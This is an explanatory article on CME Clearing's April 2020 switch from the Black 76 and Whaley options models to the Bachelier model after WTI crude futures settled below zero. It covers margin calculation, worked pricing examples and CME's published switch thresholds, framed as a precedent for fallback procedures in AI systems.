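# CME's 2020 switch to the Bachelier options model as a precedent for fallback procedures in AI systems

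## What did CME change in April 2020, and why does a clearing house need an options model?

On 20 April 2020 the price of a US crude oil futures contract fell below zero for the first time since trading in it began in 1983. The contract, for delivery in May, settled that day at minus $37.63 a barrel, according to *Trading in NYMEX WTI Crude Oil Futures Contract* (2020), a staff report from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets. CME Clearing, the clearing house of the Chicago exchange company CME Group, guarantees payment on these futures and on the options tied to them. It had been valuing the options with formulas that work only for prices above zero. On 21 April CME Clearing told member firms in *Switch to Bachelier Options Pricing Model* (2020) that it would use the Bachelier model, which allows negative prices, from the end of trading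 the next day. CME Clearing (2020) had sent out a plan for this on 8 April. On 13 August it announced in *Transition Back to Whaley and Black 76 Options Pricing Methodology* (2020) that it would return to the old models from 31 August.

The episode is relevant beyond oil because the clearing house had written down in advance what it would do if its model stopped fitting the market. Operators of AI systems face a similar question when a system encounters untested conditions.

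### Futures, options and the settlement price

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something on a later date at a price agreed now. The contract in this case covers 1,000 barrels of West Texas Intermediate (WTI), a light US crude oil, for delivery at Cushing, Oklahoma. It trades on NYMEX, a New York exchange owned by CME Group, with a separate contract for each delivery month. If the price rises by $1 a barrel, the buyer gains $1,000 and the seller loses the same amount, and the reverse happens if it falls.

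Many traders have no use for the oil and close their positions before expiry, the contract's last trading day. Traders held 634,727 May contracts at the start of April and 108,593 when the session of 20 April opened, a day before expiry. That was still far more than usual so close to expiry, and storage at Cushing was nearly full. CFTC staff say these factors coincided with the price fall but do not name a cause. Someone who bought one contract at the session's opening price of $17.73 a barrel had lost $55,360 by the end of the day.

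At the end of each day, the exchange sets a settlement price, which is used to calculate everyone's gains and losses and may differ from the price of the last trade. For the May contract on 20 April, NYMEX took the volume-weighted average gap between the May and June prices in trades that exchanged one month for the other between 2:28 and 2:30 p.m. The gap was minus $58.06. With June at $20.43, May settled at minus $37.63. The next day, the May contract expired at $10.01 and June settled at $11.57.

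Until it expires, a call option gives its holder the right to buy a futures contract at a fixed price, called the strike, and a put gives the right to sell at the strike. With the June contract at $11.57, a put with a strike of $15 would bring its holder $3.43 a barrel if exercised immediately, or $3,430 per contract. A put with a strike of $5 would bring nothing, but it still has value because oil may fall below $5 before the option expires. Its value depends on how far the futures price is likely to move in the time left, and an options model turns an estimate of that movement into a price for the option.

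If the put traded today, the clearing house can use its market price. But each delivery month has options at many strikes and expiries, and on a given day some of them do not trade. The clearing house needs a model to price those. It can use the prices of the options that did trade to calculate their implied volatility (the volatility at which the model reproduces the market price), and then apply a suitable volatility to the rest. In normal times CME used two standard models for oil options: Black 76 for those the holder can exercise only at expiry, and the Whaley model, an approximation, for those the holder can exercise earlier.

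### How the model sets the margin

A clearing house takes the place of the other party in every trade. The Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Designation of Systemically Important Financial Market Utilities* (2012) describes CME as "the seller to every buyer and the buyer to every seller". Traders therefore depend on the clearing house's solvency instead of each other's. To protect itself, the clearing house collects margin, which is collateral against losses a position might suffer before the clearing house could close it. It deals only with its clearing members, mostly banks and brokers, who collect margin from their customers.

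CME doesn't need an options model to set margin for futures. Every barrel gains or loses the same amount, so CME can charge a flat sum per contract. For WTI, that was $8,500 until 24 April 2020 and $10,000 after that, according to investingLive's *For the oil traders* (2020). An option's value doesn't change by the same amount as the oil price, so CME has to work out what the option would be worth after a bad day. In 2020 it did this with a system called SPAN, which it ran daily. CME Group's *CME SPAN Methodology Overview* describes the aim as finding the worst loss that a portfolio might reasonably incur, typically over one trading day.

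1. CME values every option, from market prices where it has them and from the model where it does not.
2. It recalculates each value under sixteen scenarios, which CME Group's *Risk Arrays* sets out one by one. In fourteen of them the futures price stays where it is, or moves up or down by a third, two thirds or the whole of a "price scan range", while volatility rises or falls. In the other two the price moves by three times the range, and CME counts only 30% of the loss.
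3. It adds up each member's gains and losses scenario by scenario and takes the worst total.
4. It adds charges for delivery risk and for positions spread across delivery months, and subtracts credits for related products that offset each other. A member that has sold options owes at least a fixed minimum, even if the scenarios show almost no risk.
5. It sets the options' current value against the result, as a credit for options the member has bought and a debit for those it has sold. CME Group's *SPAN Generates 16 Risk Scenarios, Shocking Price and Volatility* gives the reason for the debit: the seller should keep the premium in the account until the position ends.

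The model therefore supplies both today's value and the sixteen shocked values. At least once every business day, CME publishes a file of each contract's gains and losses under the shocks, which members load into their own systems.

An example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a member has sold one June put with a strike of $5 while June oil stands at $11.57. CME Group's help page *Risk Arrays - Standard* ties the scan range to the maintenance margin on the future, the amount a trader must keep on deposit. If that margin is $8,500, the range is $8.50 a barrel. This example ignores the time left to expiry and counts only what the put would be worth if exercised.

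The largest ordinary shock takes oil down to $3.07, where the put costs its seller $1.93 a barrel, or $1,930 on the contract. In the extreme scenario, oil falls by $25.50 to minus $13.93. The seller then loses $18.93 a barrel, and 30% of that loss is $5,679 on the contract. If the model doesn't allow oil to go below zero, the put can never cost its seller more than $5 a barrel, so the extreme loss counts for only $1,500. The worst of the sixteen results is then the $1,930 from the ordinary shock, and the member posts about a third as much collateral for the same position.

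These figures are simplified and are not CME's own, and CME did not explain in its notices how its software had treated a shocked price below zero before the switch. But the figures show that the problem arises in the margin run while oil still costs more than $11.

Who gets hurt depends on the direction of the error. If the model undervalues options that a firm has sold, the firm posts too little collateral. If the firm then fails after a large move, the clearing house closes the position at a loss that the collateral does not cover, and may have to draw on its guaranty fund. Members pay into that fund (the requirement stood at $4.5 billion at the end of 2011), so firms with no part in the trade share the loss. If the model overvalues the options, sellers must post more cash than their risk warrants, probably in a week when cash is scarce, and some may have to sell other positions to raise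 it. Buyers get credit for value that may not exist.

CME Clearing also raised the volatility shock for WTI options, from 40% to 50% for the nearest month and from 38% to 45% for the next, in another notice of 21 April, *Performance Bond Requirements* (2020). The increase took effect after the close on 22 April, the same evening as the new model. A member whose margin call rose that night could not tell from the total alone which change had raised it. CME has since introduced a newer method, so the sixteen scenarios no longer account for all of its margining. CME Group's *SPAN 2 Methodology and Functionality* describes this method as a blend of historical and stress losses with added charges for liquidity and concentration.

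### Negative prices, negative strikes and the model

Press accounts from that week tend to merge three changes that CME made separately.

One concerned whether the trading system would accept orders to buy or sell futures below zero. On 3 April, CME Group's *Changes to Price and Strike Price Eligibility Flags for Certain Energy Products* (2020) announced that the company would flag energy futures as eligible for negative prices but still reject orders at those prices. CME had removed this restriction by 20 April. CFTC staff record that, before the price of WTI futures went negative that day, CME's command center told exchange members that this could happen.

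Another concerned which options CME would list. A put with a strike of minus $50 gives its holder the right to hand over the contract and pay $50 a barrel, which is worth doing only if the market price is below minus $50. In its 8 April plan, CME Clearing (2020) ruled out negative strikes until it had changed models, and warned that it might not list them even then. It did list them, and thirteen puts at minus $50 traded on 27 April, according to FXStreet's *WTI put options for June trade at negative price* (2020). The headline is wrong because the strike was negative, not the option's price.

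The change of valuation model was separate from both. Futures fell as low as minus $40.32 on 20 April, two days before CME replaced the old options model, so they could trade below zero without the new one. The clearing house had also dealt with negative prices before. CME Clearing's *Testing opportunities in CME's "New Release" environment for negative prices and strikes* (2020), a notice of 15 April, cites futures on the gap between WTI and Brent, the North Sea benchmark, and options on those futures, both of which had long taken negative values. The same notice describes the planned switch from Whaley to Bachelier as one "for margining and settlements".

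News reports covered little of this. Bloomberg's *Oil Back Below Zero?* (2020) presented CME's announcement as the launch of negative options, and so did Panchal (2020), in *CME to allow listing of negative oil options effective from April 22*. Fox Business' *CME Group preparing for possibility negative oil prices persist* mentioned the model, but tied it to negative futures prices and gave the May settlement as minus $10.36, which conflicts with the CFTC's figure. CME's own wording contributed to the confusion, because one sentence of the switch notice gave both negative futures prices and negative strikes as reasons for the new model.

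### In what sense is this critical infrastructure?

CFTC staff call the oil contract part of "a critical infrastructure that is vital for the oil industry", because buyers and sellers across North America, along with many investment funds, use it as a reference for pricing physical oil.

On 18 July 2012 the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a body of US financial regulators, designated the clearing house, under the name Chicago Mercantile Exchange, Inc., a systemically important financial market utility. The CFTC's register, *Derivative Clearing Organizations (DCO)*, lists the designation. CME cleared 96% of US futures and commodity options in 2011, and the Council judged that no other clearing house could practically replace it in the short term. The Council thought a failure would most likely begin with members' losses exceeding CME's default resources, for instance during extraordinary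 volatility. According to CME Group's *Regulatory Standing*, the CFTC is now the clearing house's primary regulator, and an internal Model Risk Committee oversees independent validation of its risk models.

The direct danger is financial, because a wrong option value moves money between firms. People outside the market would feel it indirectly, through a broker that fails or an oil producer that can no longer afford to insure itself against a price fall. CME can also correct a margin call at the next run, provided the firm has survived the first one. Physical harm, such as an injured patient or a damaged power grid, can't be corrected this way, which limits how far the case applies to other kinds of infrastructure.

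### Four terms

A ferry across a bay can illustrate the terms for such procedures. Engineers have tested the boat in waves of up to two and a half metres and found it safe. This is its **validated range**, the conditions under which someone has tested a system and found it fit for its use. The operator must stop sailings once a buoy measures waves of two metres. This is the **trigger**, a condition fixed in advance that permits or requires a change. It is set below the tested limit so that a boat already halfway across has time to finish crossing before the waves reach that limit. Passengers then travel round the bay by bus, the **fallback**, which is slower but does not depend on the waves. Sailings resume when the buoy has measured waves under a metre and a half for three hours, which is the **return condition**. Without one, the operator has to decide each morning whether to resume, while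 passengers wait.

CME's standard options models worked only for prices above zero. CME set a rule to switch to a fallback if a futures contract settled below a published price, which was some dollars above zero. The fallback was the Bachelier model, which the clearing house already used for options on price differences. CME published no condition for returning to the standard models. In April it wrote that the new model would stay in place "until further notice", and in August it gave the date of the return without a reason.

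## Why does the standard model fail near zero, and what does the Bachelier model do instead?

Black 76 and the Bachelier model differ in one assumption. Black 76 assumes that the futures price changes by a percentage of itself, so the price can approach zero but never reach it. The Bachelier model instead assumes that the price changes by a dollar amount, which can take it below zero.

### How each model moves the price

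Choi, Kwak and colleagues (2021), in *A Black–Scholes user's guide to the Bachelier model*, set the two side by side. In slightly simpler notation:

- Black 76: dF = σ F dW
- Bachelier: dF = s dW

F is the futures price and dF is its change over a very short interval. dW is a random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance equal to the length of the interval in years. The Black volatility σ is a percentage per year. The Bachelier volatility s is the standard deviation of the price change over one year, in dollars a barrel.

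Suppose oil costs $10, σ is 150% and s is $15. With 252 trading days in a year, a typical daily move is about 94 cents in both models. If oil then falls to $1, the typical move shrinks to 9 cents in Black 76 but stays at 94 cents in the Bachelier model.

Each assumption leads to a formula for European options, which the holder can exercise only at expiry. For Black 76:

- call = F N(d₁) − K N(d₂)
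- put = K N(−d₂) − F N(−d₁)
- d₁ = ln(F/K) / (σ√T) + σ√T/2, and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

For the Bachelier model:

- call = (F − K) N(d) + s√T n(d)
- put = (K − F) N(−d) + s√T n(d)
- d = (F − K) / (s√T)

K is the strike, T is the time to expiry in years and ln is the natural logarithm. N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and n(x) is the height of that variable's bell curve at x. The formulas give undiscounted values, which leave out interest between today and expiry. Multiplying by e^(−rT), where r is the interest rate, gives today's price.

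Most of what follows uses these European formulas because anyone can check them in a spreadsheet. The Whaley model, which CME used for options with early exercise, goes back to *Efficient Analytic Approximation of American Option Values* (Barone-Adesi and Whaley, 1987), which presented a method meant to be quicker than the numerical ones then available. The model makes the same assumption about price moves as the European formulas, so it has the same limit at zero.

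### Visible and silent failure

Black 76 cannot price an option when the futures price is zero or negative and the strike is positive. The formula needs ln(F/K), and the logarithm of zero or a negative number is undefined. The formula also fails when the futures price is positive but the strike is zero or negative. The failure is hard to miss because the software returns an error or a blank, or crashes, depending on how it was written. Banks had already run into this problem with interest rates. Deloitte's *Interest rate derivatives in the negative-rate environment* explains that a Black model "cannot give an answer" when the forward rate is negative.

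When the oil price is just above zero, the standard formula still returns a plausible option price, with no sign that anything is wrong. The first term of the put formula is the strike, K, multiplied by a probability, and the second term only subtracts from it, so an undiscounted put can never be worth more than its strike, at any volatility. That is correct if oil cannot go below zero. But if oil can fall to minus $20, a $5 put can pay $25, and the formula leaves out that possibility.

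The cap still applies under early exercise, because exercising a put pays K − F, which is less than K as long as F is positive.

### A worked example

In this example, futures trade at $10 and the options expire in three months, so T is 0.25. The Bachelier volatility, s, is $15 a year, so s√T is $7.50. The matching Black volatility is roughly $15 divided by the $10 price, or 150%.

For a put with a strike of $5, the Bachelier model gives d = 5/7.5 = 0.667, N(−d) = 0.2525 and n(d) = 0.3194, so the put is worth −5 × 0.2525 + 7.5 × 0.3194, or $1.13. Black 76 gives d₁ = 1.299 and d₂ = 0.549, so the put is worth 5 × 0.2914 − 10 × 0.0969, or $0.49.

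| Strike of the put | Bachelier | Black 76 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $2.99 | $2.92 |
| $5 | $1.13 | $0.49 |
| $0.25 | $0.34 | less than a cent |
| $0 | $0.32 | nothing |

The standard model and the Bachelier model give similar values for options with strikes near the current price, but their values diverge at low strikes. For example, a $5 put on one contract is worth about $490 in the standard model and about $1,130 in the Bachelier model.

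In Black 76, the $5 put has a 29% chance of paying out, compared with 25% in the Bachelier model. It is still worth less in Black 76 because the average payout, when there is one, is $1.67, compared with $4.49 in the Bachelier model, where the price can fall below zero. The $0 put pays out only if the price is negative at expiry. In the Bachelier model, that has a 9% chance of happening and the average payout if it does is about $3.50, so the put is worth 32 cents.

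A Black volatility of 150% only roughly matches the Bachelier price at the $10 strike, as the first row of the table shows. An exact match would require about 154%. That would raise the Black price of the $5 put to only $0.52, so the rough match explains little of the gap between the two models' prices for that put.

At a futures price of minus $37.63, the May contract's settlement price, exercising the $5 put brings $42.63 a barrel, or $42,630 per contract. The Bachelier formula with the same volatility gives the same value to the cent, because the put is almost certain to pay at that price. Black 76 gives no value. If a programmer had kept the software running by replacing every negative price with one cent, it would have valued the put at $4.99 a barrel, about $37,600 too low per contract, and nothing would have shown that the model had failed.

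### Converting one volatility into the other

If the $5 put trades at $1.13, a clearing house can use that strike's implied volatility instead of accepting a price of $0.49. That volatility is about 218% here, compared with 154% at the $10 strike. This makes the silent failure easier to see, because the volatility required to match market prices with Black 76 rises steeply as the strike falls.

At very low strikes even this stops working. The $0.25 put is worth 34 cents in the Bachelier model, but Black 76 can't value it above 25 cents at any volatility. With these inputs, the same problem occurs at every strike below about 35 cents. Choi and colleagues warn that the usual approximation for converting Bachelier volatility into Black volatility still returns a number there, even though no Black volatility matches the price. Converting Black volatility into Bachelier volatility always works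 for a positive price and strike.

For an option whose strike equals the futures price, the conversion is roughly σ = s/F. So if the dollar volatility stays the same and the price halves, the Black volatility doubles. This table keeps the dollar volatility at $15 and the time to expiry at three months:

| Futures price | Rough Black volatility (s/F) | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 30% | 30% |
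| $20 | 75% | 75% |
| $10 | 150% | 154% |
| $5 | 300% | 336% |
| $4 | 375% | 458% |
| $2 | 750% | none |

The last row has no exact match because the Bachelier model values this option at $2.99, while Black 76 can't value a put with a $2 strike at more than $2, whatever the futures price.

A rise in Black volatility could therefore be a warning that the price is nearing zero, before the formula fails. Figures from CME Group suggest that this warning was available in 2020. Over the previous twelve years, the implied volatility of 30-day WTI options had averaged 34% and had passed 100% on only four occasions, all in December 2008. In the four weeks from 9 March 2020 it averaged 134%, with a peak of 185% on 20 March.

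Much of that rise came from the falling price. At the 2019 average of about $57 a barrel, 34% volatility is about $19 a year. At $22, roughly the price at the end of March, 134% is about $29. The comparison is rough because it pairs averages from different periods, but dollar volatility seems to have risen by about half while percentage volatility quadrupled.

The Bachelier formula can also turn the percentage volatility σ into a probability. The chance of a negative price at expiry is N(−F/(s√T)), which is close to N(−1/(σ√T)). For a 30-day option, it is practically zero at a volatility of 34%, about 0.5% at 134% and about 3% at 185%. Oil options a month before the negative settlement therefore implied about a 3% chance of a negative price. This estimate assumes a bell curve and uses a single volatility, and traders may have had other reasons to pay so much for options. CME's plan of 8 April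 relied on price levels and did not mention volatility.

High volatility in dollars would make a poor alarm for negative prices. CME Group reports that in April 2026 the standard deviation of daily price changes in WTI averaged $6.19 a barrel, a record. That is about $98 a year, several times the estimate for March 2020. Near-term oil cost around $100 a barrel at the time, so annual volatility was about 98% of the price, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.02% that the price would turn negative within a month. An alarm set at 100% volatility would nearly have gone off despite that low probability. An operator would do better to set the alarm on the probability, which also accounts for the price and the time left until expiry.

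### Hedge ratios and margin

Traders also use an options model to hedge. A firm that has sold puts loses money when oil falls, and it can offset this loss by selling futures. The model gives the number to sell, called the hedge ratio or delta, which is the change in the option's value for a $1 change in the futures price. For a put, delta is −N(−d₁) in Black 76 and −N(−d) in the Bachelier model.

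A firm that has sold 100 of the $5 puts would hedge by selling about 10 futures under Black 76 at 150% volatility, or 25 under the Bachelier model. Raising the Black volatility to 218%, so that both models give the put the same price, only increases the Black 76 hedge to about 12 futures. If the firm hedges according to its model and switches from Black 76 at 218% to Bachelier overnight, it has to sell another 13 futures the next morning, probably into a falling market.

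The deltas differ because the models hold different measures of volatility constant. In Black 76, percentage volatility stays the same when oil falls. The Bachelier model instead keeps dollar volatility the same, so percentage volatility rises as oil falls, which adds to the value of the put. Choi and colleagues show that this rise accounts for most of the difference in delta. In their example, a one-year option with 50% volatility, the deltas differ by up to 10 percentage points. Neither delta is right in general, but the Bachelier delta gives the better hedge if the size of oil's daily dollar moves doesn't depend on its price.

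Margin changes for the same reason. Choi and colleagues ran the sixteen SPAN scenarios on a one-year put whose strike equalled the futures price, with a 10% price shock and a 25% volatility shock. The seller's worst loss was 8.89% of the futures price under the Black model and 10.26% under Bachelier. For calls, the Bachelier margin was lower. So changing the model can change the margin even when every option keeps its market price and oil is well above zero. The comparison can't extend to negative prices, where the Black model is undefined.

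### An old model with newer uses

The French mathematician Louis Bachelier proposed the model in his 1900 doctoral thesis, which contained the first mathematical analysis of Brownian motion, the random process behind dW. He applied the model to options on French government bonds in Paris. *How close are the option pricing formulas of Bachelier and Black-Merton-Scholes?* (Schachermayer and Teichmann, 2007) compares his formula with the later one using his own data. The bonds had a volatility of about 2.4% a year, and the options ran for less than two months. For a one-month option, the two formulas differed by about a hundred-millionth of the bond's price.

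Schachermayer and Teichmann also prove that, for any option whose strike equals the price, with matched volatilities, the Black price is lower than the Bachelier price by at most a fraction σ²T/12 of the Bachelier price. With three months to run, that limit is 0.24% at oil's usual volatility of 34%, and 4.7% at 150%. The gap in the worked example is 2.3%. The choice of model hardly matters for such options in ordinary markets. They compare the two models to linear and compound interest, which give similar results at first and very different ones after many years.

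The thesis was almost forgotten when the economist Paul Samuelson found it in the Harvard library. In 1965 he proposed a version in which prices move by percentages, which became the basis of the Black–Scholes formula of 1973 and of Black 76. The change made sense for shares, because their prices can't be negative. In *On the implied volatility of European and Asian call options*, Alòs, Nualart and Pravosud (2025) attribute the Bachelier model's long neglect to the negative prices it allows.

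The Bachelier model came back into use for products where negative values are common, such as spread options. A spread option pays out on the difference between two prices, such as oil for delivery in two different months, and that difference can be negative because either price may be higher. The difference between two normally distributed prices is also normally distributed, so the Bachelier formula applies directly, while Black 76 gives no simple exact formula. CME Clearing was already using the Bachelier model for spread options before April 2020, and so was the rival exchange operator ICE, for spreads in Brent crude, according to a Reuters report reproduced in Finadium's *Negative US interest rates*.

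Interest-rate traders were already using the Bachelier model before the 2008 financial crisis, when few of them worried about negative rates. They had found that daily changes in rates depended little on the level of rates, as the model assumes. The model became even more useful when euro and Swiss franc rates fell below zero in the mid-2010s.

This history made the Bachelier model a credible fallback, since CME and many trading firms had used it for years. But they had used it for other products, so their experience did not show how well it would value options on the oil price itself.

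### Weaknesses of the Bachelier model

Over a wide range of prices, constant dollar volatility is no more realistic than constant percentage volatility. With s at $15, a typical daily move is 94 cents whether oil costs $10 or $100. At $100, that is a volatility of only 15%, less than half of what is usual for oil.

The model also assigns some probability to negative prices when nobody expects them. Suppose oil costs $60 a barrel and its volatility is $20 a year. The probability of a negative price after one year is 0.13%, which is too small to matter much. After four years it is 6.7%, and a put with a strike of zero is worth $1.17 a barrel. A clearing house that used this model for long-dated options in a calm market would charge sellers for a risk that hardly exists.

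The Bachelier model also understates the risk of extreme price moves. At the volatility of $29 a year estimated above, one day's standard deviation is about $1.83, so the May contract's fall of $55.36 on 20 April was about thirty standard deviations. A normal distribution makes a fall that large practically impossible, so the model would not have predicted it, although it can still value options afterward.

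Finally, the plain model uses one volatility for all strikes, but market prices usually imply a different volatility at each strike, forming a curve called the smile. Black 76 has the same defect. Choi and colleagues point out that traders rarely use either model alone to work out a fair price, and mostly use them to convert prices into volatilities and back. A clearing house can do the same and enter a separate volatility for each strike, though it needs judgement to choose volatilities for strikes where options don't trade. This is harder with negative strikes, because a newly listed strike has no past prices to learn from.

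Researchers have since built versions of the Bachelier model with a volatility smile. Baviera and Massaria (2025), in *The additive Bachelier model with an application to the oil option market*, replace the normally distributed price moves with a process that allows jumps and large moves. Three parameters control the level, tilt and curvature of their model's volatility curve. Alòs and colleagues let volatility vary randomly. The plain Bachelier model may need less of this correction than Black 76 did in 2020, since Galeeva and Ronn (2022), in *Oil futures volatility smiles in 2020*, found that the Bachelier smile was significantly flatter.

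### Did the change have to be sudden?

A family of models called displaced Black–Scholes runs continuously from Black 76 to the Bachelier model. Choi and colleagues write it as dF = σ D(F) dW, with D(F) = βF + (1 − β)A, where A is a fixed price level and β ranges from 0 to 1. Setting β to 1 gives Black 76, and setting it to 0 gives the Bachelier model with s = σA.

In between, the method amounts to adding a fixed sum, (1 − β)A/β, to both the futures price and the strike, and then using Black 76 with a volatility of βσ. The price can go negative, but not below minus the sum added. With A at $10, σ at 150% and the other inputs of the worked example unchanged, the results are:

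| β | Sum added | Price floor | $5 put | $0 put |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Black 76) | none | $0 | $0.49 | $0 |
| 0.5 | $10 | −$10 | $0.82 | $0.07 |
| 0.2 | $40 | −$40 | $1.01 | $0.20 |
| 0 (Bachelier) | no limit | none | $1.13 | $0.32 |

CME could in principle have lowered β in steps through March and April, so that option values, hedge ratios and margin changed a little each time. It could also have used a displaced model all along, with a β close to 1 while oil was expensive.

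Interest-rate markets show that this is practical. *Fast calibration of the Libor Market Model with Stochastic Volatility* (2017) uses the same shift so that a model based on logarithms can cover negative rates. But someone has to choose the size of the shift. In *A Quantitative Perspective* (2015), an interview on the website of the software company Numerix, its researcher Alexandre Antonov says that traders allowed for Swiss franc rates down to minus 2%. He warns that if rates move and the shift has to change, prices, hedge ratios and risk figures jump across the whole book. Antonov was promoting a competing model, but his objection is sound, because keeping the shift fixed postpones the jump and adjusting it often in small steps causes frequent small jumps.

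A shift of $10 puts the floor at minus $10, so it would have failed on 20 April in the same visible way as Black 76. A shift of $40, which few people would have thought too small before that day, would have handled the settlement price of minus $37.63 but not the day's low of minus $40.32.

A model can also produce negative prices while keeping percentage moves in its underlying price. *Negative Oil & Nickel Squeeze* (Zimbidis and Sircar, 2026) starts from a price that is always positive and subtracts a term for forced selling by traders who can't take delivery of the oil, so the observed price can fall below zero. Reproducing the May settlement requires an excess of such traders on the buying side equal to 87% of all open contracts. This figure assumes that May oil would have cost $13.14 without the forced selling. The model offers an explanation of the crash, but a clearing house could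 hardly have used it to set margin that evening, because nobody can observe either number directly.

The case for the Bachelier model was therefore mostly practical: it has no price floor, it doesn't require choosing a shift, and CME already used it for other products. An overnight switch is also less disruptive than the worked example might suggest, because options with a market price keep that price under either model. The switch does abruptly change hedge ratios, margin, and the values of options that did not trade that day.

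## How did CME decide when to switch, and did the plan work as written?

CME published the conditions for its overnight switch twelve days before the oil price went negative. It tied them to daily settlement prices, and on 20 April the May contract fell past every threshold between one settlement and the next. CME then made the promised switch, though a trading day later than the plan suggests. It also switched products that may never have reached their own thresholds.

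### Preparations before 20 April

CME began preparing nearly three weeks before the crash. CFTC staff record that on or about 1 April the company told them it was taking steps to support negative prices for energy futures and negative strikes for options. Terry Duffy, CME's chief executive, later cited this contact in the company's defence, saying CME had worked with regulators two weeks before announcing that it would allow negative prices (CNBC, *CME boss says his exchange is not for retail investors*).

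CME Group took its first public step on 3 April, when it announced a flag for negative prices in energy futures. From 5 April its market-data feed carried this flag and a similar one for options with negative strikes. Firms could therefore see what CME had in mind and start adapting their software while the live market stayed the same.

The plan for the options model followed on 8 April. CME Clearing called it "tested" and presented it as a precaution in case energy prices kept falling towards zero "in the coming months". On 15 April, CME Clearing let firms run their own tests in a copy of its systems called New Release. Firms could submit orders at negative prices, process the resulting positions and load margin files that already contained negative prices. The tests covered only WTI futures and the standard options on them. CME Clearing also assured firms that its trading and clearing systems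 would work normally if prices fell to zero or below.

According to CFTC staff, CME sent a notice about these tests on 13 April to firms that trade on its electronic platform. The weekly bulletin, CME Group's *CME Globex Notices* (2020), has that date in its title, but the bulletin itself is dated 16 April and refers to the clearing notice of 15 April. So firms probably had at most three trading days to test their systems before Monday 20 April.

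CME Group had told these firms in its notices that it would announce any change to the live market in a later bulletin. The CFTC's list of CME's communications contains no such announcement between 15 April and the day of the crash. The next entry is a message from CME's command center on 20 April, before the price fell below zero. A trader posted what appears to be this message on the forum NexusFi. The message lists fifteen May contracts, including crude oil, gasoline and heating oil, that "have no low limit and may trade negative". The next weekly bulletin is dated 23 April, so a firm that relied on the bulletins would have found out only after the crash.

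### The published thresholds

CME set thresholds for three groups of products, all based on the settlement price of the futures. The table lists the thresholds as CME Clearing published them, and also shows the band for the two fuels in dollars a barrel (42 gallons).

| Futures | CME "may" switch if any month settles | CME "will" switch if any month settles | Band per barrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTI crude oil | from $8 to $11 a barrel | below $8 | $8 to $11 |
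| Gasoline | from 20 to 30 cents a gallon | below 20 cents | $8.40 to $12.60 |
| Heating oil | from 20 to 30 cents a gallon | below 20 cents | $8.40 to $12.60 |

If the WTI contract for any single delivery month settled below $8, CME would move all its WTI options, along with "all related crude oil options contracts", to the Bachelier model from the following trade date. It would send out the details with one day's notice. Gasoline and heating oil had the same arrangement, each for its own options. CME kept its discretion inside the bands and did not explain how it would use it.

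CME also did not explain how it chose the numbers. It may have based them on its margin calculation. In the earlier SPAN example, the largest ordinary shock moved the futures price by $8.50 a barrel. If CME was using the same range on 8 April, the $8 threshold was close to the price at which a shock of that size would take futures to zero.

The extreme scenarios in the same example moved the price by $25.50. If CME's margin run used that move, it already included negative prices for any contract below $25.50. The nearest WTI contract closed at $22.76 on 9 April, the day after the plan came out. Part of the calculation would then have been outside the standard models' validated range while oil was still trading at twice the top of CME's band. CME gives those scenarios a lower weight, which reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

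The thresholds looked generous enough for a gradual decline. Implied volatility in March corresponded to a typical daily move of roughly $1.83 a barrel, so $11 was about six typical daily moves above zero and $8 was more than four. If oil had fallen at that pace, it would probably have spent a day or more between $11 and $8. CME could then have chosen when to switch models, and done so early, while every futures price was still positive.

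### From $18.27 to minus $37.63

The May contract settled at $18.27 on Friday 17 April. Trading for Monday opened on Sunday evening at $17.73, and the price drifted down through the night and morning. The decline sped up around noon in New York, and the gap between the best buying and selling prices widened. CFTC staff found very few orders waiting to absorb sales. On Monday, an average of four contracts were waiting at the best buying price and five at the best selling price, compared with eight at each a week earlier.

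The price was close to $4 by a little after 1 p.m., according to *Negative futures prices a failure of imagination*, a later commentary by the options data company OptionMetrics. It reached zero at 2:08 p.m. Goodman (2020), in *Inside the Biggest Oil Meltdown in History*, counts 83 contracts traded at exactly $0 within that minute. Twenty minutes later the price was minus $39.55, and at 2:29 p.m. it reached the day's low of minus $40.32. The contract settled at minus $37.63 at 2:30 p.m. Goodman reports, from CME data, that 14,913 contracts traded at negative prices that day. Only about 14% of the day's outright volume in the May contract came after 2 p.m.

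The price first rose back above zero at 8:04 that evening. It dipped below again when European markets opened and stayed near zero until the US morning. The contract expired at $10.01 on 21 April. Its discount to the June contract shrank from $58.06 at the 20 April settlement to $1.56.

CME's dynamic circuit breaker automatically pauses trading for two minutes when the price moves by 15% within an hour. On 20 April, it paused trading in the May contract more than 30 times, starting shortly before 1 p.m., and trading in the May–June price gap more than ten times. If every pause ran its full length, trading in the May contract was paused for over an hour in total. CFTC staff do not explain what the 15% is measured against once the price is at or below zero, where a percentage of the current price makes little sense.

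These pauses left the rest of the market open. A breaker halts every WTI delivery month only if the active month moves too far, and June had become the active month on 17 April. One advantage was that June could keep trading, which the exchange needed because it calculated the May settlement from the June price.

CME staff could also have intervened manually. CME Group's *Notice of Emergency Action* (2020), issued on 19 March to change the price limits for crude oil, quotes the rule that lets the command center take any action it considers appropriate to preserve the integrity of the market, including halting trading. CFTC staff describe only automatic halts on 20 April.

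All of these controls concern the trading of futures. None of them changed how the clearing house valued options.

### Why the May contract fell so far

The pandemic had cut demand for oil, and producers were slow to respond. OPEC and its allies had agreed on record cuts of 9.7 million barrels a day, but these would not start until 1 May. Storage at Cushing was about 76% full on 17 April, and press reports suggested that customers had already reserved most or all of the remaining space. Traders who still held May contracts at expiry would have had to take delivery of the oil, even if they had nowhere to store it.

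An unusually large number of traders were still in that position. Open contracts at the start of 20 April were 69% above the average for the same point in the previous twelve months. Many of the sellers used an order type called trading at settlement, which commits both sides to that day's settlement price, whatever it turns out to be, plus or minus at most ten cents. On 20 April, traders exchanged 11,568 contracts at the ten-cent limit, compared with 164 in the whole of 2019. These orders reached their lower limit before the May price went negative, which means sellers could not find enough buyers even at the largest discount allowed.

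Zimbidis and Sircar link part of this selling to Yuanyou Bao, a product the Bank of China had sold to private investors. Drawing on earlier work by Ilia Bouchouev, they report that the bank had bought WTI futures as a hedge and had to sell them on 20 April. Trading at settlement could not absorb all the orders, so the rest went into the ordinary market near the end of the session.

Their model of forced selling treats the observed price as a weighted average of two prices. The first is the price that would hold if every trader could take delivery. The second is a distorted price, which includes the cost to a trader of having to sell May oil and buy a later month instead. The weight on the distorted price is the excess of buyers who cannot take delivery, as a share of all open contracts. The cost depends on the observed price, so a fall in the price changes the cost, which then changes the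 price again.

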